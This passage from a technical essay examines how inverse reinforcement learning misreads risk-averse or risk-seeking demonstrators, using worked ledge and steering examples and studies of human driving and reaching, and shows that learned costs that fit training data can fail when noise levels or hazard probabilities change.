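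Lazzati and Metelli also show that a demonstrator who tracks neither past earnings nor the time step may do best by randomising. In their example, always taking the better of the two actions gives an expected utility of 0.31, while mixing them in a 9 to 7 ratio gives 0.48. (These figures are corrected for an arithmetical slip in the published proof, which doesn't affect its conclusion.) A Boltzmann learner can match that ratio only by treating the two actions as nearly equal in cost, although the demonstrator is mixing them on purpose.

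None of this arises when transitions are deterministic. Each deterministic policy then leads to a single known total, and an increasing utility function preserves the order of totals, so some memoryless policy is optimal, as Proposition 3.2 states. The proposition applies to demonstrators who always act optimally. A Boltzmann demonstrator with a concave utility function would still take inferior actions at different rates than a risk-neutral one, because the function changes how much worse those actions seem.

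Lazzati and Metelli provide limited evidence on whether people's choices depend on past earnings. They asked 15 lab members what they would do in a five-step decision process, for each combination of state, step and amount already earned. The participants had complete information about the process, and the rewards stood for money. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount earned. This fits the model, but the participants described their choices rather than playing the process through, and the questions drew attention to past earnings. The result also doesn't establish that a utility function of total earnings explains the dependence, because someone who is more relaxed about gambling with winnings would also give answers that depend on the amount earned.

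### Adding the past to the state

A state that leaves out something important can be enlarged to include it. Lazzati and Metelli plan with a method from Bäuerle and Rieder that pairs each state with the reward earned so far. The enlarged process gives no reward until the last step, when it gives the utility of the total earned. A risk-neutral planner can solve this problem exactly, so an altered cost does exist, but it applies to the final total rather than to the original states and actions.

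A learner can't easily use this trick, because computing the running total requires the cost function it is trying to learn. It would have to record every past state and action in order instead. With ten states and three actions, up to 30⁹ sequences, or about 20 trillion, could precede the tenth step. Even when the reward is known, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, although a planner can keep it manageable by rounding the rewards.

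Lazzati and Metelli add that changing the state this way prevents the learned reward from transferring to new environments, and transfer is the main reason to learn a reward. They prefer to learn the utility function separately from the reward.

Adding a risk parameter doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* criticises earlier risk-sensitive imitation methods for allowing only memoryless policies, and notes that Ratliff and Mazumdar's risk-sensitive IRL algorithm also assumes a memoryless demonstrator. Such a method can represent a demonstrator who is always cautious, but not one who is cautious only until the first €1,000.

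### One accident cost for two hazards

The second condition can fail even for a demonstrator who ignores the past. If the learner has only a few weights, reproducing the caution may require the same weight to have different values in different places.

Suppose a learner knows everything about the walker except the accident cost x, whose true value is 100. It watches the walker at the ledge and at a crossing, where the walker can't avoid the danger. At the crossing, an ordinary step costs 5 and has a 0.1 probability of an accident, while a hurried step costs 2 and has a 0.2 probability. The expected costs are 15 and 22, so a risk-neutral walker takes the ordinary step.

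The walker with CVaR at α = 0.1 hurries. With either step, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of accidents, so the CVaRs differ only in the step cost, and hurrying has the lower CVaR, 102 compared with 105.

With β = 1, the learner needs x = 1000 to fit the choices at the ledge, as before. At the crossing it needs x = 0, because the walker's odds there reflect only the difference of 3 between the step costs. No single value fits both, and if the data contain equal numbers of choices from the two places, the likelihood is highest at about x = 19, less than a fifth of the true accident cost. With that value, the model predicts that the walker will take the ledge more than 99% of the time, although the walker almost always takes the detour.

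So a strongly risk-averse demonstrator can lead the learner to infer an accident cost that is too low. The direction of the error depends on the risk measure. The walker with entropic risk at θ ≈ 0.084 behaves identically at the ledge but takes the ordinary step at the crossing, where x would have to be about 150. This cost is inflated but still conflicts with the 1000 from the ledge. A learner that could set a cost for each action could reproduce the behavior in either case.

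### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

The driving experiment by Singh and colleagues shows the effect of using a restricted set of features with human data. Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated lead car. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or slowed down, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The instructions were to follow as closely as possible while staying behind and avoiding any collision. After a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another for test data.

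Singh and colleagues fitted two models to each driver. Both looked about three seconds ahead and chose manoeuvres by a Boltzmann rule. The risk-sensitive model applied a nested coherent risk measure, which it learned along with the cost weights, while the risk-neutral model took expectations under the lead car's actual probabilities. Because the risk measure is nested, the risk-neutral model could have reproduced the risk-sensitive model's choices with a sufficiently flexible cost function, but its cost function had only six adjustable weights.

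The fitted weights for two of the drivers, on the four features that matter most for following distance, were:

| Cost feature | Highly risk-averse driver: risk-neutral fit | Same driver: risk-sensitive fit | Ambiguity-averse driver: risk-neutral fit | Same driver: risk-sensitive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 0.0466 | 0.0918 | 0.1884 | 0.0748 |
| Too far behind | 0.5589 | 0.5174 | 0.2313 | 0.6354 |
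| Difference in speed | 0.1052 | 0.0993 | 0.3170 | 0.1864 |
| Changes in acceleration | 0.2330 | 0.2352 | 0.0624 | 0.0562 |
| Ratio of "too close" to "too far behind" | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

The ratio in the bottom row was about seven times as high in the risk-neutral fit for the ambiguity-averse driver, whose behaviour suggested uncertainty about the odds themselves, but less than half as high for the highly risk-averse driver. If the risk-neutral model had simply inflated the cost of being close, the ratio would have been higher in its fit for both drivers.

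The features may partly explain the result for the highly risk-averse driver. This driver kept about 25 metres back on average, far beyond the 2.5 metres at which the "too close" feature takes effect. Raising that feature's weight changes the model's predictions only when some manoeuvre could bring the cars that close within the next three seconds. No feature makes a gap of 10 metres more costly than one of 25 metres, and the "too far behind" feature makes the larger gap more costly. The risk-neutral fit therefore had no feature weight that could represent this driver's risk premium well. This could explain why the "too close" weight didn't rise, but not why it halved. The fit used only one minute of driving, so it may simply be imprecise.

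The two sets of weights for this driver are close, differing by at most 0.05 on any of the four features. But modelling risk still reduced the error in the predicted gap between the cars by an average of 22.0% over the 51 test segments, each 1.5 seconds long. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the cost weights can't substitute for a risk measure. For the ambiguity-averse driver, whose weights differed a great deal between the two fits, the reduction was 13.3%.

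Across all ten drivers, the reductions in error ranged from 2.6% to 22.0%. The smallest was for a driver whom Singh and colleagues classified as risk-neutral, as one would expect if the improvement came from modelling risk. They measured the errors on a minute of driving separate from the training data, so the risk-sensitive model's extra parameters don't guarantee better predictions, even though they help it fit the training data.

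The risk-neutral model did worst when a collision was a real danger. At one point in the test, the highly risk-averse driver came within four car lengths of the lead car and braked. The risk-sensitive model predicted the braking with a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral model spread its probability widely over the manoeuvres and favoured some that would have brought the cars still closer, which Singh and colleagues call "quite absurd". A bad fit tends to flatten predictions in this way, because a Boltzmann model that ranks the actions wrongly loses less likelihood if its preferences among them are weak. The risk-neutral model did clearly better than the risk-sensitive one at four other moments for this driver, but in all of them the cars were about five or six lengths apart and a collision was unlikely.

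The risk-neutral model explained the ambiguity-averse driver's caution by giving closeness a higher cost. This looks like inflation, but it is unclear how much of the sevenfold rise is due to risk aversion. The risk-sensitive fit assigned very low probabilities to the lead car slowing down and a wide range of probabilities to it accelerating. Singh and colleagues attribute the driver's early braking to this wide range, even though a lead car that pulls away does not cause a collision. If the driver did discount the chance of the lead car slowing down, the extra weight on closeness can't simply reflect the risk of hitting that car.

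The two drivers show that the result can be inflation, a poor fit, or both. The fitted weights alone aren't enough to tell which has happened. Predictions near the hazard are a better guide, since flat or reckless ones suggest that the costs never captured the caution.

The lead car's manoeuvres had the same probabilities in the training and test minutes, so the reductions in error measure how well each model predicts driving in the environment where it was trained. Singh and colleagues did not test either set of weights on driving behind a lead car that slowed down more or less often.

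## When noise levels change

We can work out the case of a single steering correction in a crosswind by hand. A risk-neutral learner fits a cautious demonstrator perfectly at the noise level of its training data, but its learned cost predicts the wrong correction at every other level.

### A single steering correction

A car has drifted a distance x from the centre of its lane, and the driver applies a correction u. The car's next position is

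x′ = ax + bu + w,

where a is the share of the drift that persists, b is the strength of the steering, and w is a gust of wind, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The driver's cost is

Z = ru² + qx′²,

so r is the price of steering effort and q the price of ending up off-centre.

Write m = ax + bu for the position the driver is aiming at. Because the gusts average to zero, the expected value of x′² is m² + σ², and the expected cost is

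E[Z] = ru² + qm² + qσ².

The wind adds qσ² whatever the driver does, so it has no effect on a risk-neutral driver's choice. The best correction is u = −kx, with

k = abq / (r + b²q).

The gain k, the amount of correction per unit of drift, does not depend on σ². The same is true over many steps. Control engineers call this property certainty equivalence. An engineer can compute the gain for a system without noise and use it in a noisy one without loss, as Jang (2026) explains in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*.

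Now suppose the driver has entropic risk with parameter θ, and so minimises (2/θ) log E[exp(θZ/2)]. The effort ru² is certain, so it passes through the formula unchanged. The rest is a standard Gaussian integral:

E[exp(θq(m + w)²/2)] = (1 − θqσ²)^(−1/2) × exp((θ/2) × qm²/(1 − θqσ²)).

This holds as long as θqσ² is below 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by 2/θ gives

ρ(Z) = ru² + [q/(1 − θqσ²)] m² − (1/θ) log(1 − θqσ²).

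The last term does not depend on u. The other two are the risk-neutral objective with q replaced by

q̂ = q / (1 − θqσ²).

The cautious driver therefore steers exactly like a risk-neutral driver who cares more about staying centred. Because the two objectives differ only by a constant, the match also holds for Boltzmann drivers, as with ĉ, and no data from this noise level can be used to detect the error.

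A cautious driver aims closer to the centre, despite the extra steering effort, because wind makes the cost more variable when the car is already off-centre. If the driver aims at the centre, a gust of 1 in either direction gives a squared miss of 1. If the driver aims 2 to the right, the same gusts give squared misses of 1 or 9.

The formula also has a simpler form, 1/q̂ = 1/q − θσ². *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference* (2021) gives its counterpart for systems with many dimensions, and credits Jacobson with introducing this kind of risk-sensitive control. Over many steps, Jang's equations make the same adjustment at each step to the cost of everything that follows. (Jang's θ is half the θ used here.)

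The gain alone determines only the ratio of q to r, so a learner that sees only the average correction could equally underestimate how tiring the driver finds steering. A learner that knows a Boltzmann driver's β can use the scatter in the corrections to estimate q and r separately. It then recovers r correctly, and all of the error is in q.

### The same driver in more and less wind

Let a = b = r = q = 1 and θ = 0.5. A learner watches the driver at σ² = 1, infers q̂ = 2 and reproduces the driver's gain of 2/3.

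| Wind variance σ² | Driver's gain | q̂ if the learner fits again | Gain predicted by the fit at σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.67 |

The driver's gain rises to 0.8 when the wind variance rises to 1.5, and falls to 0.5 when there is no wind. The learner predicts 2/3 in both cases, because a risk-neutral planner's gain doesn't depend on the wind variance, whatever the value of q. A self-driving car with the learned cost would therefore correct too little in strong wind and too much in calm air.

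How much this matters depends on how much the noise changes. On a calm day, the driver's cost under the learned policy is 0.56x² instead of 0.50x², or 11% higher. At σ² = 1.5, the part of the entropic risk that depends on steering is also 11% higher than necessary, but at σ² = 1.9 it is 2.8 times as high as necessary.

Putting the risk premium somewhere else does not help. The identity for ĉ would leave q at 1 and add a penalty of m² for aiming off-centre. This penalty also produces a gain of 2/3 at σ² = 1 and at every other noise level. At the ledge, two altered costs that fit equally well could lead to different choices elsewhere, but here both make the same wrong prediction when the noise level changes.

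A learner that collects new data after each change in the weather will get the behaviour right every time. It will also report that the driver's dislike of being off-centre doubled, from 2 to 4, when the wind variance rose from 1 to 1.5. The driver's q was 1 throughout. Since 1/q̂ falls in a straight line as σ² rises, with slope −θ, varying the noise on purpose is one way to tell risk aversion from cost. (Steering strength does not enter q̂ in this one-step problem, although it does once there are two steps.)

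For a driver who likes risk, the effects reverse. At θ = −0.5 and σ² = 1, q̂ is 0.67 and the gain is 0.4, so the learner underestimates how much the driver cares about the lane.

### Why the formula breaks down at σ² = 2

At σ² = 2, θqσ² reaches 1 and the formula divides by zero. The probability density of a gust w falls off as exp(−w²/4), while the exponentiated cost of that gust grows at least as fast as exp(w²/4) in at least one direction. Their product doesn't decay to zero in that direction, so the expectation is infinite. Every correction then has infinite entropic risk, and the driver has no reason to prefer one to another. As σ² rises toward 2, the gain approaches 1, so the driver cancels nearly all of the drift, however much effort that takes.

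At this point there is no longer any well-defined behaviour to learn from, so the learner is not at fault. Jang likewise takes the failure of this condition as a sign that the optimisation problem has no solution, and notes that the condition always holds for risk-seeking controllers.

Control theorists call the limit "neurotic breakdown". *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) simulates a robot in gusts and compares an entropic controller with one that limits risk differently. The two behave similarly when the entropic parameter is below about 0.006. At 0.01, near the breakdown, the entropic controller's state errors and control effort become excessive because it treats the wind as an opponent.

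We should not expect real drivers to break down like this, because the result depends on unbounded gusts and an unbounded cost. According to *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019), the entropic objective is well defined for any choice of controls when the dynamics are bounded.

The breakdown also disappears if the driver minimises the mean cost plus θ/4 times its variance, which is what entropic risk amounts to when θ is small. In that case

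q̂ = q + θq²σ²,

which is only 2 at σ² = 2. *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2020) finds the same pattern over many steps for a controller with a variance-type limit on risk: it corrects harder in directions that are both costly and noisy. The dependence on noise is therefore not peculiar to the exponential, even though the breakdown is.

### Lopsided gusts, other risk measures and unsteady hands

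The result that caution changes only q requires symmetric noise. Suppose the wind averages zero but occasionally blows hard to the right. *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators* shows that a risk-averse controller then aims at a point shifted away from the heavy gusts. With the same numbers as before, σ² = 1, and gusts whose cubes average 1, the mean-variance driver steers 0.1 to the left even when the car is exactly in the centre.

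A risk-neutral learner that assumes the driver wants to be in the centre cannot explain this. If the learner can also fit the preferred position, it will place it 1/6 to the left of centre. The driver has no such preference and is only leaving room for the next big gust.

CVaR causes a different problem. For a driver with α = 0.1 who is far to the right of the centre, the worst tenth of outcomes comes from gusts that push the car further right, and those gusts average about 1.75σ. With a, b, r and q equal to 1, the best correction is approximately

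u = −(x + 1.75σ) / 2.

The driver corrects half the drift, as a risk-neutral driver would, and adds a roughly constant push towards the centre. This push grows with the noise. At σ = 1 the ratio of correction to drift is 0.59 when x = 10 and 0.54 when x = 20. A learner would need q̂ to be about 1.43 at x = 10 and 1.19 at x = 20, so no single value fits both. The driver still corrects more in stronger wind, but a learner restricted to quadratic costs now fits the driver's behaviour badly even before the wind changes.

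Noise in a controller's own actions does no harm if the cost applies to the control actually carried out. Jang proved that, under this condition, the noise leaves the risk-sensitive gain unchanged. Such noise may be added for exploration, or as a secret random signal that helps detect an attacker who replays old sensor readings.

In the driving example, suppose the wind variance is 1 and the driver's hands now shake with variance 0.5. The total variance of the car's next position is 1.5, the same as in the stronger wind, but the driver's gain stays at 2/3 instead of rising to 0.8. Shaking moves the correction above or below its best value, and both errors are equally costly, so the driver has no reason to aim anywhere else. If the cost covered only the intended effort, the gain would rise to 0.8 after all. The learned cost of 2 therefore predicts the right gain for a driver with shakier hands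 and the wrong one for a driver in stronger wind. (Shaking has its own breakdown, at a variance of 2/3 with these numbers.)

### Six people steering a drifting ball

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert's *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (2010) tested whether people's gains depend on noise. Six right-handed adults (mean age 25) held the handle of a robotic device while watching a virtual ball. The ball took one second to travel 15 cm to a target line. Random forces pushed it left and right on the way, and participants could push back by moving the handle sideways.

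Participants received penalty points on each trial for a control cost, proportional to the squared force summed over the trial, and an error cost, proportional to the squared distance by which they missed the centre of the line. The screen showed both costs as bars and numbers, drew the error cost as a parabola above the line, and displayed the participant's average score. The experimenters told participants to minimise their average number of points, which is an instruction to be risk-neutral.

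The four conditions combined low or high noise with a small penalty for steering or one ten times as large. Without steering, the ball's typical miss was five times as large under high noise as under low noise. In each condition, participants did 50 training trials and then 300 test trials, of which Nagengast and colleagues analysed the last 250.

To measure the gain, they regressed the force a participant applied 0.9 seconds into the trial on the ball's position and velocity 0.15 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time. On average, this explained 81% of the variance. A risk-neutral controller would have the same coefficients at both noise levels.

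Position gains rose with the noise, significantly so for five of the six participants when the penalty for control was low and for four when it was high. The gains also fell when the penalty increased, so participants were responding to the points. Velocity gains did not change significantly for any participant, but they changed only modestly in the simulated risk-averse controller too, so this result is weak evidence for or against risk aversion.

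A second measure, the share of total points spent on control, pointed the same way. A risk-neutral controller keeps this share the same at both noise levels, but the share rose with noise for five participants when the penalty for control was low and for four when it was high. Nagengast and colleagues explain this as accepting a sure penalty for control to reduce an uncertain penalty for error. This measure comes from the same movements as the gains, so it isn't independent evidence.

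They also estimated each participant's risk parameter separately at the two levels of control cost, and the two estimates were consistent for five of the six participants. This consistency is harder to explain away than the rise in gains, because one parameter had to account for the effect of noise at both levels.

### What a risk-neutral learner would infer from the ball

The true costs are unknown in most demonstrations, but in this experiment they were shown on the screen. Nagengast and colleagues did not fit a risk-neutral cost to each condition, but their results imply what such a fit would find. If the cost of control is held at its displayed value, a risk-neutral model can match a higher gain only by raising the cost of missing the centre. For every participant whose gain rose, the fitted cost of missing would therefore be higher at the high noise level, although the parabola on the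 screen was the same. Someone comparing the fits for the two noise levels would think that the participant had started to care more about accuracy.

This may help to explain why risk-neutral models worked well in earlier research on movement. Nagengast and colleagues point out that earlier studies did not vary the noise systematically, and either fitted the relative weights of error and effort to the data or set them to a reasonable value in advance. When the noise level is fixed, a fitted weight can account for the effects of caution, so the model's fit does not reveal that caution was involved.

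### Other explanations for the higher gains

The experimenters changed how much force the ball received per centimetre of hand movement, so that participants would move their hands about as far at both noise levels. If participants didn't fully adapt to the new setting, their gains would appear to change for reasons unrelated to risk. To check for this, Nagengast and colleagues compared participants who had started with one setting to those who had started with the other, and found no difference in the first 15 trials. Each group contained three people, so the check could have missed a sizeable effect.

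They could make this comparison only when the control cost was high. When it was low, the randomisation happened to give all six participants the same order of noise levels, so practice and noise changed together. The low-cost result, five out of six, looks stronger but is therefore less secure. In the high-cost condition, three people did each order, and four of the six still raised their gains.

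Participants' steering made the ball hit the line at a right angle less often than if they had left it alone. This counts against another possible explanation, that they wanted right-angled impacts, like those of fingers grasping an object, and had to work harder for them in more noise.

Imperfect vision was a more serious candidate explanation. Someone who can't see the ball exactly has to estimate its position, and the best way to do that depends on how noisy its motion is, even for a risk-neutral person. Nagengast and colleagues simulated a risk-neutral controller with realistic sensory noise and a delay of 150 milliseconds. They then added uncertainty about the target's position, up to ten times as large as the uncertainty about the ball's. In both cases, the controller's gains didn't change appreciably between noise levels.

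They also considered whether participants cared about something other than the displayed points. In pointing tasks, people's dislike of errors seems to level off for large errors, but this would have made participants seek risk, which they mostly avoided.

They did not rule out the opposite shape, in which a participant might mind large misses more than the parabola implied, for example in proportion to the fourth power of the miss. The expected fourth power of m + w is m⁴ + 6m²σ² + 3σ⁴, and the middle term increases the benefit of aiming closer to the centre as σ² rises. This participant would steer harder in more noise while being risk-neutral. The conclusion that people were risk-averse therefore depends on the assumption that they adopted the points as their own costs. Nagengast and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty that people who are risk-averse about money are not risk-averse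 about the logarithm of money.

Participants may also have been guarding against the possibility that they misunderstood how the ball moved. A controller that does this behaves much like a risk-averse one, as Nagengast and colleagues note, and we can't tell the two apart from the behaviour alone.

### When people can't see the target

Uncertainty about the present raises the same issue as noise in the future. In *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012) asked six students to reach through a target whose sideways position varied from trial to trial. On half the trials the target stayed visible. On a quarter, participants saw only a brief flash of five dots scattered around it, and on the rest they saw nothing and had to rely on where it usually was. Once they passed the target, the handle they were holding could resist their movement. In one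 block there was no resistance, in the next it was weaker on the left, and in the last it was weaker on the right.

Let the participant's best guess of the target's position be μ, with variance s², and suppose they cross at y. If missing costs Q(y − x)², where x is the target's position, and resistance costs cy, the expected cost is

Q(y − μ)² + Qs² + cy.

The best y is μ − c/(2Q), so a risk-neutral participant shifts by c/(2Q) towards the easy side. This shift does not depend on s², just as the gain did not depend on the wind.

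Five of the six participants instead went straight through the target when they could see it, shifted towards the easy side when it was blurred, and shifted further when it was invisible. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that these participants were risk-sensitive.

It was not caution, however. With entropic risk, the shift becomes

(c/2)(1/Q − θs²),

which grows with uncertainty only if θ is negative. In these terms the participants were risk-seeking. Grau-Moya and colleagues say that such a person "hopes" that the target is in one of the positions that take less effort. A risk-neutral learner would conclude that participants cared less about hitting the target when they couldn't see it well, so the fitted cost would be too low instead of too high.

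This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the cost of missing is quadratic. Participants heard one sound for a hit and another for a miss, however wide the miss was. If they cared only about hits, a small shift would greatly reduce their chance of a hit when they could see the target, but barely reduce it when the target might be anywhere. For a narrow target, the reduction from shifting slightly further is inversely proportional to the cube of their uncertainty. A risk-neutral participant with this hit-or-miss cost would therefore also shift more as the target became harder to see.

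Grau-Moya and colleagues discuss a related idea, that people care less when hits are unlikely, but reject it because it implies that people would also move away from small targets in plain view. That objection doesn't rule out a hit-or-miss cost, since moving away from a visible target gives up a good chance of hitting it.

### Later experiments

Later work supports the claim that people's movements respond to risk, but not that each person has a fixed degree of caution. In Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, participants chose between a movement with a known effort and one whose effort could turn out higher or lower. The experimenters varied the average effort of the risky movement while holding its variance fixed, and found the point at which each person was indifferent between the two. They could reject risk neutrality for 11 of the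 14 participants, most of whom were risk-seeking. The same laboratory had earlier found caution in steering, so a learner's error could change direction between two tasks done by the same person.

In *The effect of model uncertainty on cooperation in sensorimotor interactions*, Grau-Moya, Hez and colleagues had people play a game against a virtual partner, where the payoffs were forces that opposed their movements. The players initially showed risk-sensitive biases, then changed how much they cooperated depending on the partner's sensitivity to risk. This is further evidence against risk neutrality, but it doesn't show how gains differ across noise levels.

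Higher stakes can also raise a gain. In *Reward-Dependent Selection of Feedback Gains Impacts Rapid Motor Decisions*, people resisted a sideways push more strongly when they were reaching for a more valuable target. The stakes really had changed in this case, so a learner that inferred a higher cost of missing would have been right. A stronger correction can therefore come from higher stakes or from more noise acting on a cautious person, and a single measurement of the gain is not enough to tell which.

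*Different Control Strategies Drive Interlimb Differences in Performance and Adaptation* attributes stronger corrections to a third cause, robust control, a strategy that resists disturbances without relying on an accurate model of them. When a force that grew with speed disturbed people's reaching, they used larger feedback gains with the nondominant arm, even though that arm's forces matched the disturbance less accurately. Participants facing a noisier ball could also have been using robust control.

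None of these experiments repeats the central feature of the 2010 study, which changed the noise while the costs stayed on the screen. The direct evidence that people's gains rise with noise under a known cost therefore still comes from that study's six participants.

Researchers still disagree about whether people can plan optimally for noise in their own movements, as Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) report in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* found that people continued to plan poorly under risk even after seeing how variable their movements were. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, people made eye movements towards a bar with a reward region and a penalty region. Those who learned their reward after every trial were less averse to losses, and landed closer to the best position,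 than those who received other kinds of feedback. A risk parameter estimated with one kind of feedback may therefore be wrong for the same task with another, even if the noise stays the same.

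## When hazard probabilities change

When more wind spread the car's position more widely, every altered cost that fitted the driver made the same wrong prediction. At the ledge, changing the probability of an accident makes the altered costs give different predictions. One learner accounted for the walker's detours by assigning an accident a cost of 1000 instead of 100. Another kept the accident cost at 100 and added a cost of 18 for walking by the ledge. With an accident probability of 0.02, both value the short route at 24, as the walker does. At any other probability their values differ, so at most one can match the walker's.

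### Three new ledges

Suppose both learners now plan for three new ledges. The short route still costs 4 in time and effort, and an accident still costs the walker 100. The accident probability changes at each ledge, and the cost of the detour changes at two of them. Each learner is given the new numbers and takes the route with the lower expected cost under its fitted costs.

| Environment | Accident probability | Cost of detour | Walker | Accident-cost learner | Ledge-charge learner |
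|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ledge | 0.02 | 10 | 24, detour | 24, detour | 24, detour |
| Ledge with a railing | 0 | 10 | 4, short route | 4, short route | 22, detour |
| Icy ledge | 0.1 | 50 | 104, detour | 104, detour | 32, short route |
| Crumbling ledge | 0.5 | 150 | 104, short route | 504, detour | 72, short route |

The ledge-charge learner detours around a ledge that nobody can fall from, which wastes 6 per walk. On the ice it makes the opposite mistake, taking a route that the walker rates as more than twice as costly as the detour, and it has an accident on one walk in ten. At the crumbling ledge it makes the right choice, although its value of 72 is too low.

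The accident-cost learner fails only at the crumbling ledge, but it fails badly there. By the walker's own costs, the short route costs at most 104, even with an accident, while the detour always costs 150. So the walker, though cautious, takes the short route despite its 50% chance of an accident. The learner takes the detour, which is worse whether or not an accident would have happened on the short route.

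### How far an inflated accident cost carries over

The accident-cost learner's results follow from the cap in CVaR's risk envelope, which *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also uses. The cap limits each outcome's distorted probability to 1/α times its true probability. An accident's distorted probability also can't exceed 1, so the worst case multiplies the true probability p by 1/α when p is at most α, and by 1/p when p is larger.

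The walker's value for the short route is

4 + 100 × min(p/α, 1),

and the accident-cost learner's is

4 + (100/α) × p.

With α = 0.1, the walker's and learner's values are equal for every p up to 0.1. Above that, the walker's value stays at 104 because it treats an accident as certain, while the learner's rises by 10 for each percentage point. The learner's value at the crumbling ledge is 504, which would require an impossible accident probability of 5 if the learner used the true accident cost.

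The transfer is exact only if the training probability is also at or below α. Consider a more cautious walker with α = 0.01. At the training ledge, this walker treats an accident as certain and values the short route at 104, so the learner infers an accident cost of 5000. At a ledge with an accident probability of 0.01, the walker's value is still 104 but the learner's is 54. The learner understates the danger below the training probability and overstates it above. The range of probabilities with exact transfer is widest at α = 1, where the demonstrator is risk-neutral, and shrinks as the demonstrator becomes more cautious.

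When several things can go wrong, the range applies to their combined probability. Suppose the walker can fall, at a cost of 100, with probability 0.02, or twist an ankle, at a cost of 20, with probability 0.09. These probabilities sum to 0.11, so the worst tenth of outcomes includes every fall but only 0.08 of the 0.09 probability of a twisted ankle. The CVaR is 36, while a learner that had multiplied both costs by ten would compute 38. The error is small here because only the milder harm gets too much weight.

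### Why a ledge charge errs in both directions

The risk premium on the short route is 100 × (min(10p, 1) − p). It is 0 behind a railing, 18 at the training ledge, 90 on the ice and 50 at the crumbling ledge, and it returns to 0 when an accident is certain, because then there is no risk left. The ledge-charge learner's fixed charge of 18 equals the premium only at p = 0.02 and, by coincidence, at p = 0.82. The learner is too reckless between those values and too timid outside them.

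A compromise between the two learners doesn't help. Any accident cost x and ledge charge y with 0.02x + y = 20 fits the training data, and we can ask which of these pairs would choose correctly at each new ledge:

- At the railing, the charge must be below 6.
- On the ice, it must be below 13.5.
- At the crumbling ledge, it must be above 14.75.

No pair satisfies all of these conditions. The halfway fit, an accident cost of 550 with a charge of 9, produces detours around both the railed ledge and the crumbling one.

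How the learner chooses among tied fits therefore affects what the robot does. Picking the fit with the smallest squared changes gave a charge of about 17.99 or 3.6, depending on the units of the accident cost. A robot with the first fit would cross the ice, at a one-in-ten risk of an accident, while one with the second would go round.

### Ambiguity and misreading

Some of these errors do not depend on caution. A risk-neutral walker for whom an accident really cost 1000 would produce the same demonstrations at the training ledge. A learner that attributed them to a ledge charge would again detour around the railing and cross the ice.

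Theorem 52 of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies to behaviour models under which shifting reward between the possible next states leaves behaviour unchanged, provided that the expected reward stays the same. The ledge charge and the inflated accident cost differ by such a shift. For these models, the theorem states that the learned reward need not have the same optimal policies as the true one once the transition probabilities change, even if the learner's model is correct.

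For the cautious walker, every tied cost gives the wrong choice at one of the three ledges. The risk-neutral walker's tied costs include the true one, which gives the right choice at all three.

The usual remedy for this ambiguity is to collect demonstrations from several environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward recovered from two experts transfers to any other transition probabilities. The experts must share a reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in these probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which environments to observe so that the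 learner needs fewer demonstrations.

For the cautious walker, the benefit of the extra data depends on which second ledge the learner sees. If that ledge has an accident probability of 0.05, the walker values the two short routes at 24 and 54. Only an accident cost of 1000 with no ledge charge fits both values, and this is the cost that matches the walker exactly over the widest range of probabilities. If the second ledge is the crumbling one, the values are 24 and 104, and only an accident cost of about 167 with a ledge charge of about 16.7 fits. The learner then matches the walker exactly at both ledges, yet it values the icy route at about 37 and takes it.

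### Other kinds of caution

The exact range is specific to CVaR. The walker with entropic risk at θ ≈ 0.084 also values the training ledge at 24 but reacts differently to other probabilities. The same is true of someone who misjudges the odds. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model a pessimist by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse, then rescaling. At the ledge, this multiplies the odds of an accident by a constant. If the constant is 12.25, the pessimist treats a probability of 0.02 as 0.2 and so also values the short route at 24.

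| Value of the short route | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 24 | 104 | 104 |
| Entropic risk at θ ≈ 0.084 | 24 | 52 | 88 |
| Pessimist about the odds | 24 | 62 | 96 |
| Inflated accident cost | 24 | 104 | 504 |
| Ledge charge | 24 | 32 | 72 |

For the entropic walker and the pessimist, the inflated accident cost is too high both on the ice and at the crumbling ledge. It is slightly too low when an accident is less likely than in training. At an accident probability of 0.01, for example, the entropic walker's value is 16 and the learner's is 14.

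A learner that allows for caution can still infer the wrong kind of caution. If the detour around the ice cost 60, the CVaR walker and the pessimist would take it, while the entropic walker would cross the ice. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for utility functions. Even if the learner knows the reward and models the demonstrator's attitude to risk, several utility functions can explain the training behaviour, and some of them predict the wrong behaviour after the transition probabilities change.

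### When the misreading does no harm

Either fitted cost is good enough to imitate the walker at the training ledge if the learner finds the exact fit, which it may not do in practice.

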